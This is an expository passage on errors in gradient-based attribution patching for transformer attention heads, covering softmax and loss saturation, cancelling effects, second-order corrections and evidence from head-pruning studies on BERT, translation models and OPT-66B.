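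$\Lambda$ can't be read directly from a model, so Zhang and Wang estimated it from the curvature at three points along each line. The resulting bound held for 82% of the combinations of head and prompt in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. A bound using the true $\Lambda$ would always hold, so some of their estimates were too low. In GPT-2, the typical estimate fell steadily from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, which makes sense because the output of an early head passes through more nonlinear layers. The estimates for Gemma-2-2B did not show this decline.

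The errors described in this section are differences between the estimated and true effects of changing one head. If two heads can each perform the same function without the other, removing only one has no effect, so an estimate of zero is correct.

### Saturated attention

If a head chooses between two tokens with attention scores of 6 and 0, the softmax puts a weight of 0.998 on the first token. Changing that token's key so that its score drops to $-2$ lowers the weight to 0.119, a change of $-0.878$. With two tokens, the slope of a weight $p$ with respect to its score is $p(1-p)$, which is only 0.0025 at the start. The gradient estimate multiplies this slope by the score change of $-8$ to get $-0.020$, which is about 44 times too small.

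In the other direction, from $-2$ to 6, the slope at the start is 0.105 and the estimate is 0.840, close to the true change of 0.878. So the accuracy of an estimate can depend on which of the two prompts is used to compute the gradient. Swapping the prompts doesn't always help. Between scores of 6 and $-6$, the weight changes by 0.995, but the curve is nearly flat at both ends, so the estimate is only 0.030 from either end.

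With more tokens, the slopes form a matrix, the softmax Jacobian:

$$J = \text{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top, \qquad J_{ij} = \frac{\partial p_i}{\partial s_j}$$

Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is

$$\text{tr}(J) = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

The trace is 0 when one token gets all the attention, and reaches its maximum of $1 - 1/n$ when $n$ tokens share it equally. In the two-token example, it starts at 0.005, and the maximum is 0.5. Because $J$ has no negative eigenvalues, a trace near zero means that no small change in the scores can move the weights much, though a large change still can.

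Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, use this trace to predict whether a model has answered a question correctly. They hypothesize that training stabilizes the attention patterns behind reliable answers, which then become sharp and receive small gradients. They ran 1,000 trivia questions through five training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a small language model. For each pair of consecutive checkpoints, they selected the 10% of questions on which the probability of the right answer had risen most. On those questions, the average trace fell relative to the middle 80%. The difference was small, 0.0035 over all the intervals, but it appeared in every one. If the pattern is general, training pushes heads towards the flat regions where gradients on attention scores are least informative about large changes.

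Saturation in a head's attention softmax affects gradient-based estimates for the head's queries and keys, and for earlier heads that influence them. It doesn't affect the gradient on the head's own gate or output, because both come after the softmax.

Kramár and colleagues patch queries and keys separately from outputs, and their query-key fix recomputes the softmax instead of approximating it. For the query at position $i$:

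1. Combine the query from the replacement prompt with the keys from the ordinary prompt, and apply the softmax to get new attention weights $A'_{ij}$.
2. Subtract the ordinary weights $A_{ij}$.
3. Multiply each difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, and add up the products.

In the two-token example, step 2 gives the full change of $-0.878$. The gradient on an attention weight is $g_i \cdot W_O v_j$, so the sum in step 3 is

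$$\sum_j (A'_{ij} - A_{ij})\; g_i\cdot W_O v_j = g_i\cdot(o'_i - o_i)$$

where $o'_i$ is the head's output under the new weights. The fix therefore computes the new head output exactly and then applies ordinary attribution patching to it. Any remaining error comes from later in the model.

Keys take more work, because one key affects the attention of every position that can read from it. Recomputing every row of the pattern for every key would take work proportional to the cube of the number of tokens. Kramár and colleagues avoid this with a property of the softmax: changing one score leaves the other tokens' weights in the same proportions to each other. If the score of token $j$ changes by $\Delta s_j$, the log odds of its weight, $\log\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$, change by the same amount. That gives the new weight $p'_j$ directly, and the estimated effect through one row is

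$$\frac{p'_j - p_j}{1-p_j}\Bigl(\gamma_j - \sum_k p_k\gamma_k\Bigr)$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the gradient on the weight $p_k$. The work now grows with the square of the number of tokens, as it does in ordinary attention. Fixing all the queries and keys together costs less than two forward passes.

### Saturated loss

The loss also has flat regions. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and the right answer leads by 2 logits without a certain head and by 12 with it. The loss at a margin of $d$ is $\log(1+e^{-d})$, so removing the head raises the loss by 0.127. The slope at a margin of 12 is minus the probability of the wrong answer, about $-0.000006$, so the gradient estimate is a rise of only 0.00006, roughly 2,000 times too small. If the metric is the logit difference instead, the estimate is a fall of exactly 10, which is the true effect, because the gate multiplies a fixed contribution.

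The loss is a convex function of the margin, so its tangent never lies above the curve. When a head contributes linearly to the margin, the gradient can therefore underestimate the harm of removing a useful head and overestimate the benefit of removing a harmful one, but it cannot err in the opposite direction.

Suppose a second head subtracts 10 from a margin that would otherwise be 12, leaving a margin of 2. Removing this head lowers the loss by 0.127, exactly as much as removing the helpful head raises it. But the slope at a margin of 2 is $-0.119$, so the gradient-based estimate of the fall is 1.19. A score based on the absolute gradient would be almost 20,000 times as high for the harmful head as for the helpful one, although removing either head changes the loss by the same amount.

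Measuring the logit difference avoids this, but the result depends on which wrong token is compared with the right one, as Kramár and colleagues note. They used the negative log probability of the right token instead. The choice of wrong token may be somewhat arbitrary when a prompt has several reasonable continuations. A better metric also doesn't remove the nonlinearity elsewhere in the model. For feed-forward neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, an open research model, Zhang and Wang report an error of 41% under the log probability and 39% under the logit difference.

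### Effects that cancel

A head's output influences the model's answer directly, because it stays in the residual stream until the end, and indirectly, because later layers use it as input. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is $-0.95$, the total is 0.05. Back-propagation adds its estimates of the two effects. If it estimates the direct effect correctly but the indirect effect as $-0.9975$, an error of 5%, the total becomes 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value. A 5% error in the other direction gives 0.0975, nearly twice the true value.

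Self-repair produces this pattern because a later head that compensates for an earlier one has an opposite effect on the answer. The absolute value in the head importance score prevents positive and negative totals from cancelling across examples, but it doesn't prevent this cancellation, which happens inside the gradient for a single example.

Kramár and colleagues designed GradDrop for this problem. A gradient is a sum over paths, where each path passes through some of the later layers and skips the rest. For each layer in turn, GradDrop back-propagates while setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to the stream to zero, which deletes every path through the layer. With $L$ layers, this gives $L$ estimates $\hat\Delta_\ell$, and the final score is

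$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\bigl|\hat\Delta_\ell\bigr|$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because dropping the head's own layer always gives zero.

In the example, with 12 layers and an indirect effect that runs entirely through one of them, dropping that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00. Dropping the head's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.0025, as before. The score is $(1.00 + 0.025)/11$, or 0.093. This is no closer to the true 0.05 than the estimate that happened to come out high, but the head no longer looks negligible. In a model with 80 layers the same calculation gives 0.015, so dropping layers gives less protection against overlooking a head in deeper models.

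Kramár and colleagues argue that GradDrop rarely creates new problems. Most layers have little to do with any one component, so dropping them barely changes that component's estimate, and the score can rise a lot only where large effects cancel. They present this as a plausibility argument and rely on experiments to support it.

To check whether cancellation was the cause, they divided the direct effect by the total effect, which gives a ratio of 20 in the example. For the three neurons in Pythia-12B that plain attribution patching had underestimated most and GradDrop had corrected, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. The first two neurons fit the explanation well. The third has no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

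GradDrop needs one extra backward pass per layer, or about half as many if the software reuses intermediate results. It is most useful on a single pair of prompts. Different effects nearly cancel on different prompts, so averaging over many pairs reveals most components that one pair would miss, even without GradDrop. Kramár and colleagues recommend the query-key fix without GradDrop for attention components tested on many pairs.

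Parts of a single activation can also have opposing effects. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) split an activation into perpendicular parts and prove that, to first order, the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole if the other parts have the opposite effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small Alibaba language model, patching one direction of the final state on movie reviews moved the answer three times as far as patching the entire state. Tanyel and Ayvaz had trained that direction to produce the desired answer, which favours directions with large effects.

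A single head's output may contain two large parts with opposite effects, so that removing the whole output changes little. A low score for that head is correct, even though each part alone would change the answer a good deal.

### Curvature in later layers

The model adds a head's output to the residual stream, and addition is linear, so any curvature in the effect of a head gate comes from later layers or from the metric. Later attention layers multiply queries by keys and apply a softmax. Feed-forward networks apply nonlinear functions, and in many recent models they also multiply two quantities computed from the stream, which creates a quadratic term like the one in the first example.

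If an earlier head's output moves a later head's attention score from 6 to $-2$, the gradient passes back through the same flat region of the softmax, so the estimate for the earlier head is just as poor. The query-key fix doesn't help, because it recomputes the softmax only when patching the later head's own queries or keys.

Layer normalisation divides the stream by its size before it enters each layer. Kramár and colleagues repeat Nanda's observation that this makes the gradient inaccurate when a patch replaces much of the stream. Suppose a patch changes a two-entry stream from $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$. Both vectors have length 1, so the normalised stream changes by $(-1, 1)$. Lengthening or shortening a vector doesn't change its direction, so the gradient ignores any change along the original vector and estimates $(0, 1)$ instead. Nanda's remedy of treating the divisor as a constant during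 back-propagation gives the right answer here. The problem is probably smaller for one head than for a whole layer, because a head usually supplies only a small part of the stream.

Zhang and Wang propose a correction for downstream curvature in general. They add the second-order term to the estimate:

$$\hat\Delta_2 = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top(\nabla^2 m)\,\delta$$

Storing the Hessian would be impractical. For a head with 64 numbers at each of 100 positions, it has about 41 million entries. But the correction only needs the Hessian multiplied by $\delta$, called a Hessian-vector product, and back-propagation can compute that directly:

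1. Back-propagate from the metric to get $g$, and keep the record of how the software computed it.
2. Take the dot product $g\cdot\delta$, treating $\delta$ as a constant.
3. Back-propagate from this number to the head output. The result is $(\nabla^2 m)\,\delta$.
4. Take its dot product with $\delta$, halve it, and add it to the first-order estimate.

In the softmax example, the correction is $-0.079$, which brings the estimate from $-0.020$ to $-0.098$, still far from the true value of $-0.878$. Where a softmax is flat, its slope and curvature are both almost zero, so neither reflects the steep section further along.

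The multi-step version divides the change into $K$ equal parts. It recomputes the gradient and the curvature at the start of each part and adds up the corrected estimates:

$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\,g_k\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top(\nabla^2 m)_k\,\delta\right]$$

The subscript $k$ marks derivatives taken at $o + k\delta/K$. On the softmax example, four steps give $-0.949$ and eight give $-0.894$, so the error falls from 0.071 to 0.015, roughly following the theoretical bound, which is proportional to $1/K^2$. A single step can increase the error when the change is large. On sentences like Nanda's about John and Mary, Zhang and Wang found that one step more than doubled the error in Pythia-410M, while five steps brought the error below that of plain attribution patching.

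Their reliability score compares the size of the correction with the original estimate:

$$R = \frac{|\delta^\top(\nabla^2 m)\,\delta|}{2\,|g\cdot\delta|}$$

The recommended threshold is between 0.1 and 0.3. The softmax example scores about 4 and the helpful head in the loss example about 5, so both would be flagged, even though one correction step fixes neither estimate. For one head in GPT-2 Small, the correction raised the estimate from 0.174 to 0.404, which gives a score of 1.32, but the true effect was 0.765.

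A low reliability score doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. Suppose two tokens have equal attention scores and one score rises by 8. The slope is 0.25, so the estimated change in attention weight is 2, which is impossible because the weight can't exceed 1. The true change is 0.5. Yet the reliability score is 0, the best possible value, because the softmax curve has zero curvature at its midpoint.

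### What the correction costs

Zhang and Wang suggest scoring every component for reliability and correcting only the flagged ones. They report that this captures 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. The saving is hard to understand, because the numerator of the reliability score is twice the magnitude of the correction, so scoring every head already requires the computation needed to correct every head. The score makes more sense as a guide to which heads need several steps or a direct experiment.

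Computing the correction for all heads together raises another problem. Zhang and Wang describe a way to do this in two backward passes per prompt, by putting every component's change into one vector $\delta$ and reading off each component's share of the Hessian-vector product. For head $i$, this gives

$$\tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top(\nabla^2 m)_{ii}\,\delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}\delta_i^\top(\nabla^2 m)_{ij}\,\delta_j$$

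The sum includes interactions with the other heads, whose gates don't change when only head $i$ is removed. In the earlier model that needs both heads, $m = \xi_1\xi_2$, the plain gradient estimate for removing either head is $-1$, which is exact. The combined correction adds $\tfrac12$, because the mixed second derivative is 1 and the correction is computed with both gates changing by $-1$. The corrected estimate is therefore $-\tfrac12$, half the true effect.

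Computing a separate Hessian-vector product for each head leaves out interactions between heads, but requires a backward pass for each one. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, the correction takes more compute than patching the head directly, which needs one forward pass and gives the exact effect. Direct patching therefore seems better for heads at the top of a list or those with a high reliability score.

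### Integrating over one gate

Averaging the gradient along the whole path removes the error completely, at least in principle. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$\int_0^1 m'(\xi)\,d\xi = m(1) - m(0)$$

The right-hand side is the metric with the head in place minus the metric without it, which is the ablation effect with its sign reversed. The result doesn't rely on a Taylor series, so it holds however curved $m$ is between the two endpoints. It also holds for patching if the path runs from the original output to the replacement.

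Integrating the gradient with respect to a head's gate from 0 to 1 gives that head's effect only if every other gate stays at 1. Hao and colleagues use a different path, which scales all the heads in a layer together.

In practice one averages the gradient at a limited number of points, and the estimate depends on where they are. For the helpful head in the loss example, ten points at the centres of ten equal intervals give 0.123, close to the true 0.127. Twenty points at Hao and colleagues' gate values of 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1 give only 0.099. This estimate is too low because the loss is steepest when the head is almost removed, and their spacing places each point at the flatter end of its interval.

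Tanyel and Ayvaz use a single gradient, taken halfway between the original and replacement states. The second-order errors on the two sides of the midpoint cancel, leaving only third-order and higher terms. For the attention score that moves from 6 to $-2$, the estimate becomes $-0.840$ instead of $-0.020$. For a move from 6 to $-6$, however, the midpoint falls on the steepest part of the curve, and the estimate is $-3$ but the true change is $-0.995$.

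Every point on one head's path needs its own forward and backward pass, and other heads can't share these passes because their paths go through different versions of the model. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten points per head require 10,240 forward and 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for one of their tasks.

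This takes about as much compute as 30,000 forward passes per prompt. Ablating all 1,024 heads separately takes only 1,024 forward passes and has no approximation error, so integrating over a gate makes little sense if only the ablation effect is needed. Integration can also divide a head's exact effect among token positions, or among individual attention connections if the path scales the head's attention pattern.

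### Are fixes near the component enough?

Zhang and Wang claim that most of the error in attribution patching comes from how the later part of the network responds, rather than from the nonlinearity at the patched component. They call earlier local fixes "structurally incomplete", including AtP\*, which combines the query-key fix with GradDrop. But Kramár and colleagues found that the query-key fix raised the ranking of many important queries and keys that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low.

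The test behind the claim used feed-forward neurons, each of which applies an activation function $f$ to an input $z$. Zhang and Wang compared the metric's curvature with respect to $z$ against $f''(z)$. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. A correction based on $f''(z)$ had an error above 750%.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Writing $m$ as a function of the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

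$$\frac{d^2 m}{dz^2} = m'\bigl(f(z)\bigr)\,f''(z) + m''\bigl(f(z)\bigr)\,f'(z)^2$$

The local part of the curvature is $m'f''$, and the slope $m'$ differs in size and sign from neuron to neuron. So $f''$ alone could be almost uncorrelated with the total curvature even if the rest of the network were perfectly linear, which would make $m''$ zero and all the curvature local.

But in their own measurements on neurons, most of the error was local, meaning that it came from approximating the neuron's activation function. Replacing a neuron's input has the same true effect as replacing its output, since the input determines the output. Yet the typical error of attribution patching in Pythia-410M was 35% for inputs and 4% for outputs, and the gap was nearly the same in the larger Pythia-2.8B. The two estimates differ only in that the one for inputs approximates the activation function, while the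 one for outputs computes it exactly. Kramár and colleagues had used neuron outputs in their own tests for this reason.

For attention heads, the claim that the error comes from later in the model is right, but it almost follows from the choice of what to patch. Zhang and Wang patched head outputs, which have no nonlinearity of their own, so the error can only arise later. Kramár and colleagues also patched queries and keys, which feed straight into a softmax. Their results can both be true, because the query-key fix computes the new head output exactly but leaves the same downstream error as any patch of a head output. In that sense the fix is incomplete.

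The direct comparison between the two methods is also largely inconclusive. Zhang and Wang had no official code for AtP\* and wrote their own version, and their description of it differs from the original in two ways. They say it linearises the softmax, which the original recomputes exactly. They also say GradDrop suppresses components whose activations move into a different region of a nonlinear function, but the original GradDrop deletes paths through one layer at a time, so it isn't a local fix. For a head gate or a head output, GradDrop is also the only part of the original AtP\* that changes the estimate.

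## Evidence from pruning

The head importance score began as a way to decide which heads to delete. In a pruning experiment, researchers rank all the heads by score, remove the lowest tenth, measure how well the model still does its task, remove the next tenth, and continue until few or no heads remain. Plotting performance against the share of heads removed gives a pruning curve, and a good ranking keeps the curve flat for longer than a random order does. *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) used a variant that masked parts of BERT for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its full performance.

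The pruning curve depends only on the order of the heads, so squaring every score would leave it unchanged. A flat curve therefore shows that the model performs about as well when the lowest-ranked heads are all removed together. It doesn't show that a head with a score of 0.4 contributes twice as much as one with a score of 0.2, or that either score is close to the effect of removing that head alone.

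### One head at a time, then many

Michel and colleagues tested two models. One was an English-to-French translator, in which an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder produces the translation. It has 288 heads: 96 for attention within the encoder, 96 for attention within the decoder, and 96 for attention from the decoder to the encoder's output. The other was BERT, further trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

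"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" (Michel et al., 2019) first reports the effect of zeroing heads one at a time. The intact translation model scored 36.05 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Only 8 of the encoder's 96 heads changed BLEU by a statistically significant amount when removed, and removing 4 of those 8 raised it. The most harmful single removal lowered BLEU by 0.53 points. At the paper's 1% significance level, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 96 tests.

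"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" then reports the effect of reducing one layer at a time to its single best head. Performance barely fell for most layers, but reducing the translation model's last encoder-decoder attention layer lowered its score by 13.56 BLEU points. When the best head was chosen on separate data, the loss was not statistically significant in half of the translation model's layers and all of BERT's.

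"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" used the gradient score to choose which heads to remove from across the whole model. The translator could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance fell noticeably, and removing more made it fall sharply. On other tasks, BERT could lose 50% (judging whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether two sentences are paraphrases) or 60% (judging sentiment). Removing any one of 88 of the translator's 96 encoder heads had no significant effect, but the translator could not lose nearly that proportion of its heads at once without performing worse.

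The three kinds of attention also differed in how much pruning they tolerated. Removing more than 60% of the heads that read from the encoder ruined the translations, but the model still reached a BLEU of around 30 with only 20% of the heads left in either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention. In a smaller translator, Michel and colleagues repeated the pruning at different stages of training. After one or two passes over the data, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, which suggests that the heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass on, the model kept 85 to 90% of its BLEU score with up to 40% of its heads removed.

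More recently, Choi and colleagues found larger losses when they pruned BERT by the same gradient score, estimated from 32 examples. The average score over eight language tasks fell from 86.8 to 84.5 with 30% of heads removed and to 79.5 with 50% removed. On the sentiment task, removing half the heads lowered the score by five points, whereas Michel and colleagues had seen no noticeable loss at 60%. The small sample may be part of the reason. But removing heads at random lowered the average much further, to 79.6 at 30% and 69.8 at 50%, so even a rough gradient score helps identify which heads BERT can do without.

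### Why the gradient order beat single-head ablation

Michel and colleagues also pruned heads in the order given by their single-head ablations, starting with those whose removal had hurt performance least. This order did worse than the gradient order. That seems odd, because the gradient only estimates what ablation measures exactly. The ablation order also had an advantage, since it was computed on the same test data as the pruning curve.

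Accuracy changes only when an answer changes, so single-head ablation scored by accuracy can miss a head that supports many right answers but is decisive for none of them. Suppose a model chooses between two answers. Without heads A, B and C, the right answer trails by 1 logit. A and B each add 2 in its favour and C adds nothing, so the right answer leads by 3. Removing any one head leaves the answer right, so all three heads score zero. A pruning order based on those scores may well remove A and B first, which would make the answer wrong.

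The gradient of the loss separates heads A and B from head C. At a lead of 3 logits, the loss falls by 0.047 for each additional logit, so the gate gradient has a size of about 0.095 for A and B and 0 for C. Removing A alone actually raises the loss by 0.26, so the estimate is far too small, but it still ranks the heads correctly, which is enough for pruning.

In this example, though, ablation would also have ranked the heads correctly if it had measured the loss instead of accuracy. The gradient-based ranking was better only because it used the loss.

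The gradient score had two other advantages. First, it averages absolute changes, while the ablation score averages signed ones, so a head can have a low ablation score only because its help on some examples cancels its harm on others. Removing many such heads can do a lot of damage. Heads with low absolute scores barely affect the loss on any example, at least to first order, so their combined effect is more likely to stay small. Second, the gradient score was normalised by layer, which helps keep pruning from emptying a layer early.

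A fairer comparison would rank heads by the average absolute change in the loss when each is removed, with the same normalisation. Michel and colleagues didn't run that comparison, so their result shows only that one practical method beat another, not that a gradient measures a head's influence better than removing the head does.

Hao and colleagues ranked BERT's heads on four tasks in three ways: by the drop in accuracy from ablating each head alone, by the gradient score, and by their own attribution score, which averages gradients along a path. Both gradient-based rankings did much better than ablation. But they computed all three from 200 examples, so the measured drop in accuracy could only be a multiple of half a percentage point. Most of BERT's 144 heads change few answers when removed alone, so many of them must have tied or differed by one or two examples, which made this version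 of ablation a weak baseline.

Pruning by the two gradient-based rankings gave similar accuracy until few heads were left. On the task of judging how two sentences relate, with 10% of heads remaining, accuracy was about 60% under the attribution score and 40% under the gradient score, which isn't much better than guessing among the three possible answers. A single gradient computed on the intact model should do worst here, because this is where the pruned model differs most from the intact one. In practice, an engineer would have stopped pruning long before this point.

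Hao and colleagues also removed the two heads with the highest attribution from every layer, and accuracy fell drastically. The model still performed well when only two heads were kept in every layer. Ranking heads by their average attention weights produced smaller differences. These results are better evidence for the attribution ranking than a flat accuracy curve alone, because a model with many spare heads can give a flat curve even under a mediocre ranking.

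### When the remaining heads can adapt

Some studies keep training the model while pruning its heads. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) added a gate to each head of a trained translation model. They drew each gate's value at random from a distribution that can produce exactly 0 or 1, and continued training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. Gradient descent adjusted both the ordinary weights and each gate's chance of being closed. By the end, almost every gate was either nearly always open or nearly always closed.

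Voita and colleagues pruned heads only in the encoder. Removing 38 of its 48 heads lowered BLEU by 0.15 on one English-to-Russian dataset, and removing 44 lowered it by 0.25 on film subtitles. They froze the decoder during pruning so that it couldn't compensate for the removed heads.

These numbers are far higher than the 20% that Michel and colleagues could remove from their translator, but the two studies measured different things. A gate gradient in the intact model estimates a head's influence while the other heads stay unchanged. Learned gates find a small set of heads that can perform the task after adapting. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) makes this distinction and notes that if the remaining heads change too much, they no longer correspond one-to-one with the original heads. Voita and colleagues saw some of this change. As they removed more heads, some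 that had attended to neighbouring words also began to track grammatical relations, so a surviving head may be one that was easy to repurpose.

They also ranked heads by layer-wise relevance propagation, which doesn't use gradients. It starts from the model's highest logit and passes that value back through the network as relevance, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. The total stays constant from layer to layer, and the method ignores nonlinear activation functions. In every layer, a few heads received far more relevance than the rest. Many of them had recognisable functions, such as attending to an adjacent word or to a verb's subject, and the learned gates also shut off heads with these functions last.

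This agreement between two quite different methods is encouraging, though they agree more on types of head than on individual scores. Relevance mostly agreed with confidence. The one clear exception was the most relevant head in the first layer, which pointed to the rarest words in the sentence and had low confidence, so a score based on confidence alone would have ranked it near the bottom.

Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) tested how much the choice of heads matters when a model can be retrained after pruning. In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, they removed heads at random and then fine-tuned the remaining model. Removing 60% of each translation model's 144 heads lowered BLEU by at most 0.15. Removing half of BERT's heads lowered performance by an average of less than one percentage point across four tasks.

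Most of BERT's robustness to random head removal comes from fine-tuning after the cut. When Budhraja and colleagues removed half of the heads at random and then fine-tuned the model, its score on judging how two sentences relate fell by 0.7 points. When Choi and colleagues removed the same share at random without retraining, the score on that task fell by 17 points.

Budhraja and colleagues chose some of their head counts to match those of Voita and colleagues, so the two studies can be compared. Both used 2.5 million English-Russian sentence pairs. The table gives BLEU scores. Its last column gives the range over three ways of dividing the heads between encoder and decoder, and each figure in that column is an average over three random draws.

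| Heads kept, of 144 | Learned gates | Same number of heads, trained from scratch | Random removal, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 29.09 |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 | 28.96–29.13 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 | 28.48–28.78 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 | 27.95–28.04 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 | 26.95–27.83 |

With 75 heads left, the choice of which heads to remove hardly matters. With 26 left, pruning with learned gates lowers the score by 0.7 points, and random removal lowers it by 1.3 to 2.1. The models come from separate training runs with slightly different starting scores, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points mean little, but the gap at 26 heads is large enough to suggest that selection helps when few heads remain. At moderate pruning levels, good performance after retraining is not evidence for a ranking, because removing heads in random order works about as well.

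Budhraja and colleagues judged a head's importance by its location, such as whether it was in the layers where Voita and colleagues had found that heads survived longest. They never computed gradient scores, so their paper does not show that such scores are useless for pruning, although its title might suggest that it does. At 50% pruning, keeping the heads in those layers and removing the others gave a BLEU of 29.01, and doing the reverse gave 29.35. Neither choice was consistently better at other pruning levels. In BERT, removing the top layers' heads was no better or worse overall than removing the bottom layers', but removing heads from the middle layers was worse than removing them from both ends in 14 of 16 comparisons.

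A head's layer doesn't seem to be a reliable guide to its importance without retraining either. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025) argues that heads in high layers matter less because the vectors at different token positions become more alike, which makes attention nearly uniform. But a head with uniform attention still adds an average of the values to the residual stream, and later computations may depend on that average. On the grammar task, Choi and colleagues found that pruning by gradient score first removed mainly heads in BERT's lower layers.

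### A 66-billion-parameter model

In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) applied the head importance score to OPT-66B, a Meta language model with 64 layers of 72 heads each. They judged it infeasible to ablate all 4,608 heads separately, though they did ablate the 64 feed-forward networks.

They tested the model on 14 tasks, including science questions and reading comprehension, without fine-tuning it. The model had to pick up each task from a prompt containing zero, one or five solved examples, which is called in-context learning. For each task and number of examples, they ranked the heads and removed them 10% at a time. Average accuracy changed little until about 70% of the heads were gone. For feed-forward networks, the limit was about 20%, or 10% when the prompt contained solved examples.

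Removing 70% of the heads raised zero-shot accuracy on two tasks. On another, the intact model already did badly, so there was little accuracy to lose. Bansal and colleagues suggest that large models of the time may have been undertrained, which would mean that the 70% figure is specific to models like OPT-66B. They also note that ranking the heads once and removing the lowest-ranked ones tends to underestimate how many can be removed.

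The experiment compares rankings from different tasks but doesn't include a random ranking as a baseline, so the flat part of the curve is evidence of how many heads the model can lose more than of how good the score is. The comparisons between tasks do test the score. Removing up to 50% of the heads using another task's ranking barely affected accuracy. At 70%, using the ranking from ReCoRD, a task with long reading passages, sharply reduced accuracy on COPA and Winogrande when the prompt contained no solved examples.

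The overlap between the tasks' head rankings explains this result. The rank correlation between ReCoRD and either COPA or Winogrande was only 0.13, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. But ReCoRD's top 30% of heads included 71% of COPA's top 30% and 76% of Winogrande's, compared with the 30% expected by chance. At 50% pruning, most of the heads that matter for COPA remain under either ranking. Pruning 70% by ReCoRD's ranking leaves only its top 30%, which excludes more than a quarter of COPA's top 30%.

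Bansal and colleagues also looked for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. They scored every head on prefix matching (finding the earlier occurrence) and on copying, using random sequences of tokens repeated several times. Removing the 20% of heads with the lowest gradient scores only slightly reduced the model's total prefix-matching ability, which fell steeply only after 40% of heads were removed, while total copying ability fell steadily from the start.

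The heads with low importance scores do little prefix matching, though many of them can copy. That fits the idea that induction heads help with in-context learning in large models. But the evidence is an overlap between two sets of scores, so it doesn't show how much accuracy on any of the tasks depends on the heads' ability to match prefixes.

### Rankings across tasks and training runs

A pruned model is only useful if the ranking used to prune its heads holds on new data. Michel and colleagues repeated their single-head ablations on a second test set for each model, with text from different sources. For both models, the effects of removing each head were correlated across the two test sets at above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same.

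Results were more mixed across tasks. Hao and colleagues found that attribution scores were highly correlated among three BERT tasks that compare two sentences, but that different heads were important for judging sentiment. In OPT-66B, head rankings were positively correlated for every pair of the 14 tasks, and rankings for the same task with different numbers of solved examples had an average correlation of about 0.4. Bansal and colleagues averaged the scores over all 14 tasks and tried the combined ranking on two new ones. It came within one or two percentage points of the task's own ranking on mathematics questions, but did less well on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

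At 70% pruning, the combined ranking also did better on ReCoRD than the ranking based on ReCoRD alone. This would make sense if scores from one task are noisy estimates of a head's importance for that task, and averaging over tasks removes some of the noise.

Importance scores also vary between training runs. *Picking the Underused Heads* (2023) computed gradient scores for BART-large after fine-tuning it with different random seeds and learning rates. The scores differed between runs, although some heads scored consistently high or low. The paper averaged the scores over runs and excluded heads whose scores varied widely. A score from one fine-tuned model therefore describes that model and only partly reflects the task or the original network.

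### Adding entropy, and rescoring after each removal

Choi and colleagues combined the gradient score with entropy to protect heads with focused attention. With 30% of BERT's heads removed, the combined score gave an eight-task average of 85.2, compared with 84.5 for the gradient score alone. With 50% removed, the averages were 81.4 and 79.5, and with 10% removed they were nearly equal. The largest gain was on judging grammar at 50% pruning, from 59.5 to 68.5. On ViT-Large, an image model, removing only 20% of heads by the gradient score left an average accuracy of 55%, compared with about 83% for the combined score.

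The ViT result suggests that the gradient order can fail early in some models. But the combined score has an advantage because it is tuned for each task and level of pruning. At one end of its range, it is nearly the same as the gradient score alone, so a well-tuned version should rarely do worse. Part of the gain comes from having several rankings to choose from. Separating this part from the value of entropy itself would require tuning an unrelated second signal in the same way.

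The entropy-only baseline, as the paper describes it, removes the heads with the most focused attention first, which is the opposite of what the combined score does. With 30% of heads removed, it averaged 73.6, worse than random removal. This gives some support to protecting focused heads, but it doesn't show how well entropy alone would work if the least focused heads were removed first.

In one reported case, BERT misclassified a film review after gradient-based pruning. Several of the removed heads had attended strongly to words that expressed sentiment. Removing them could plausibly have caused the mistake, but the attention weights in one example don't show that it did.

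Guo and Sheridan's method, Greedy-Gnorm, scores heads using only gradients and recalculates the scores after each removal, because a head that was redundant at first may become essential once another is removed. With about 20% of BERT's heads left, accuracy fell from 96.82% to 90.08%. Greedy-Gnorm outperformed pruning by attention entropy and random pruning on BERT and three related models.

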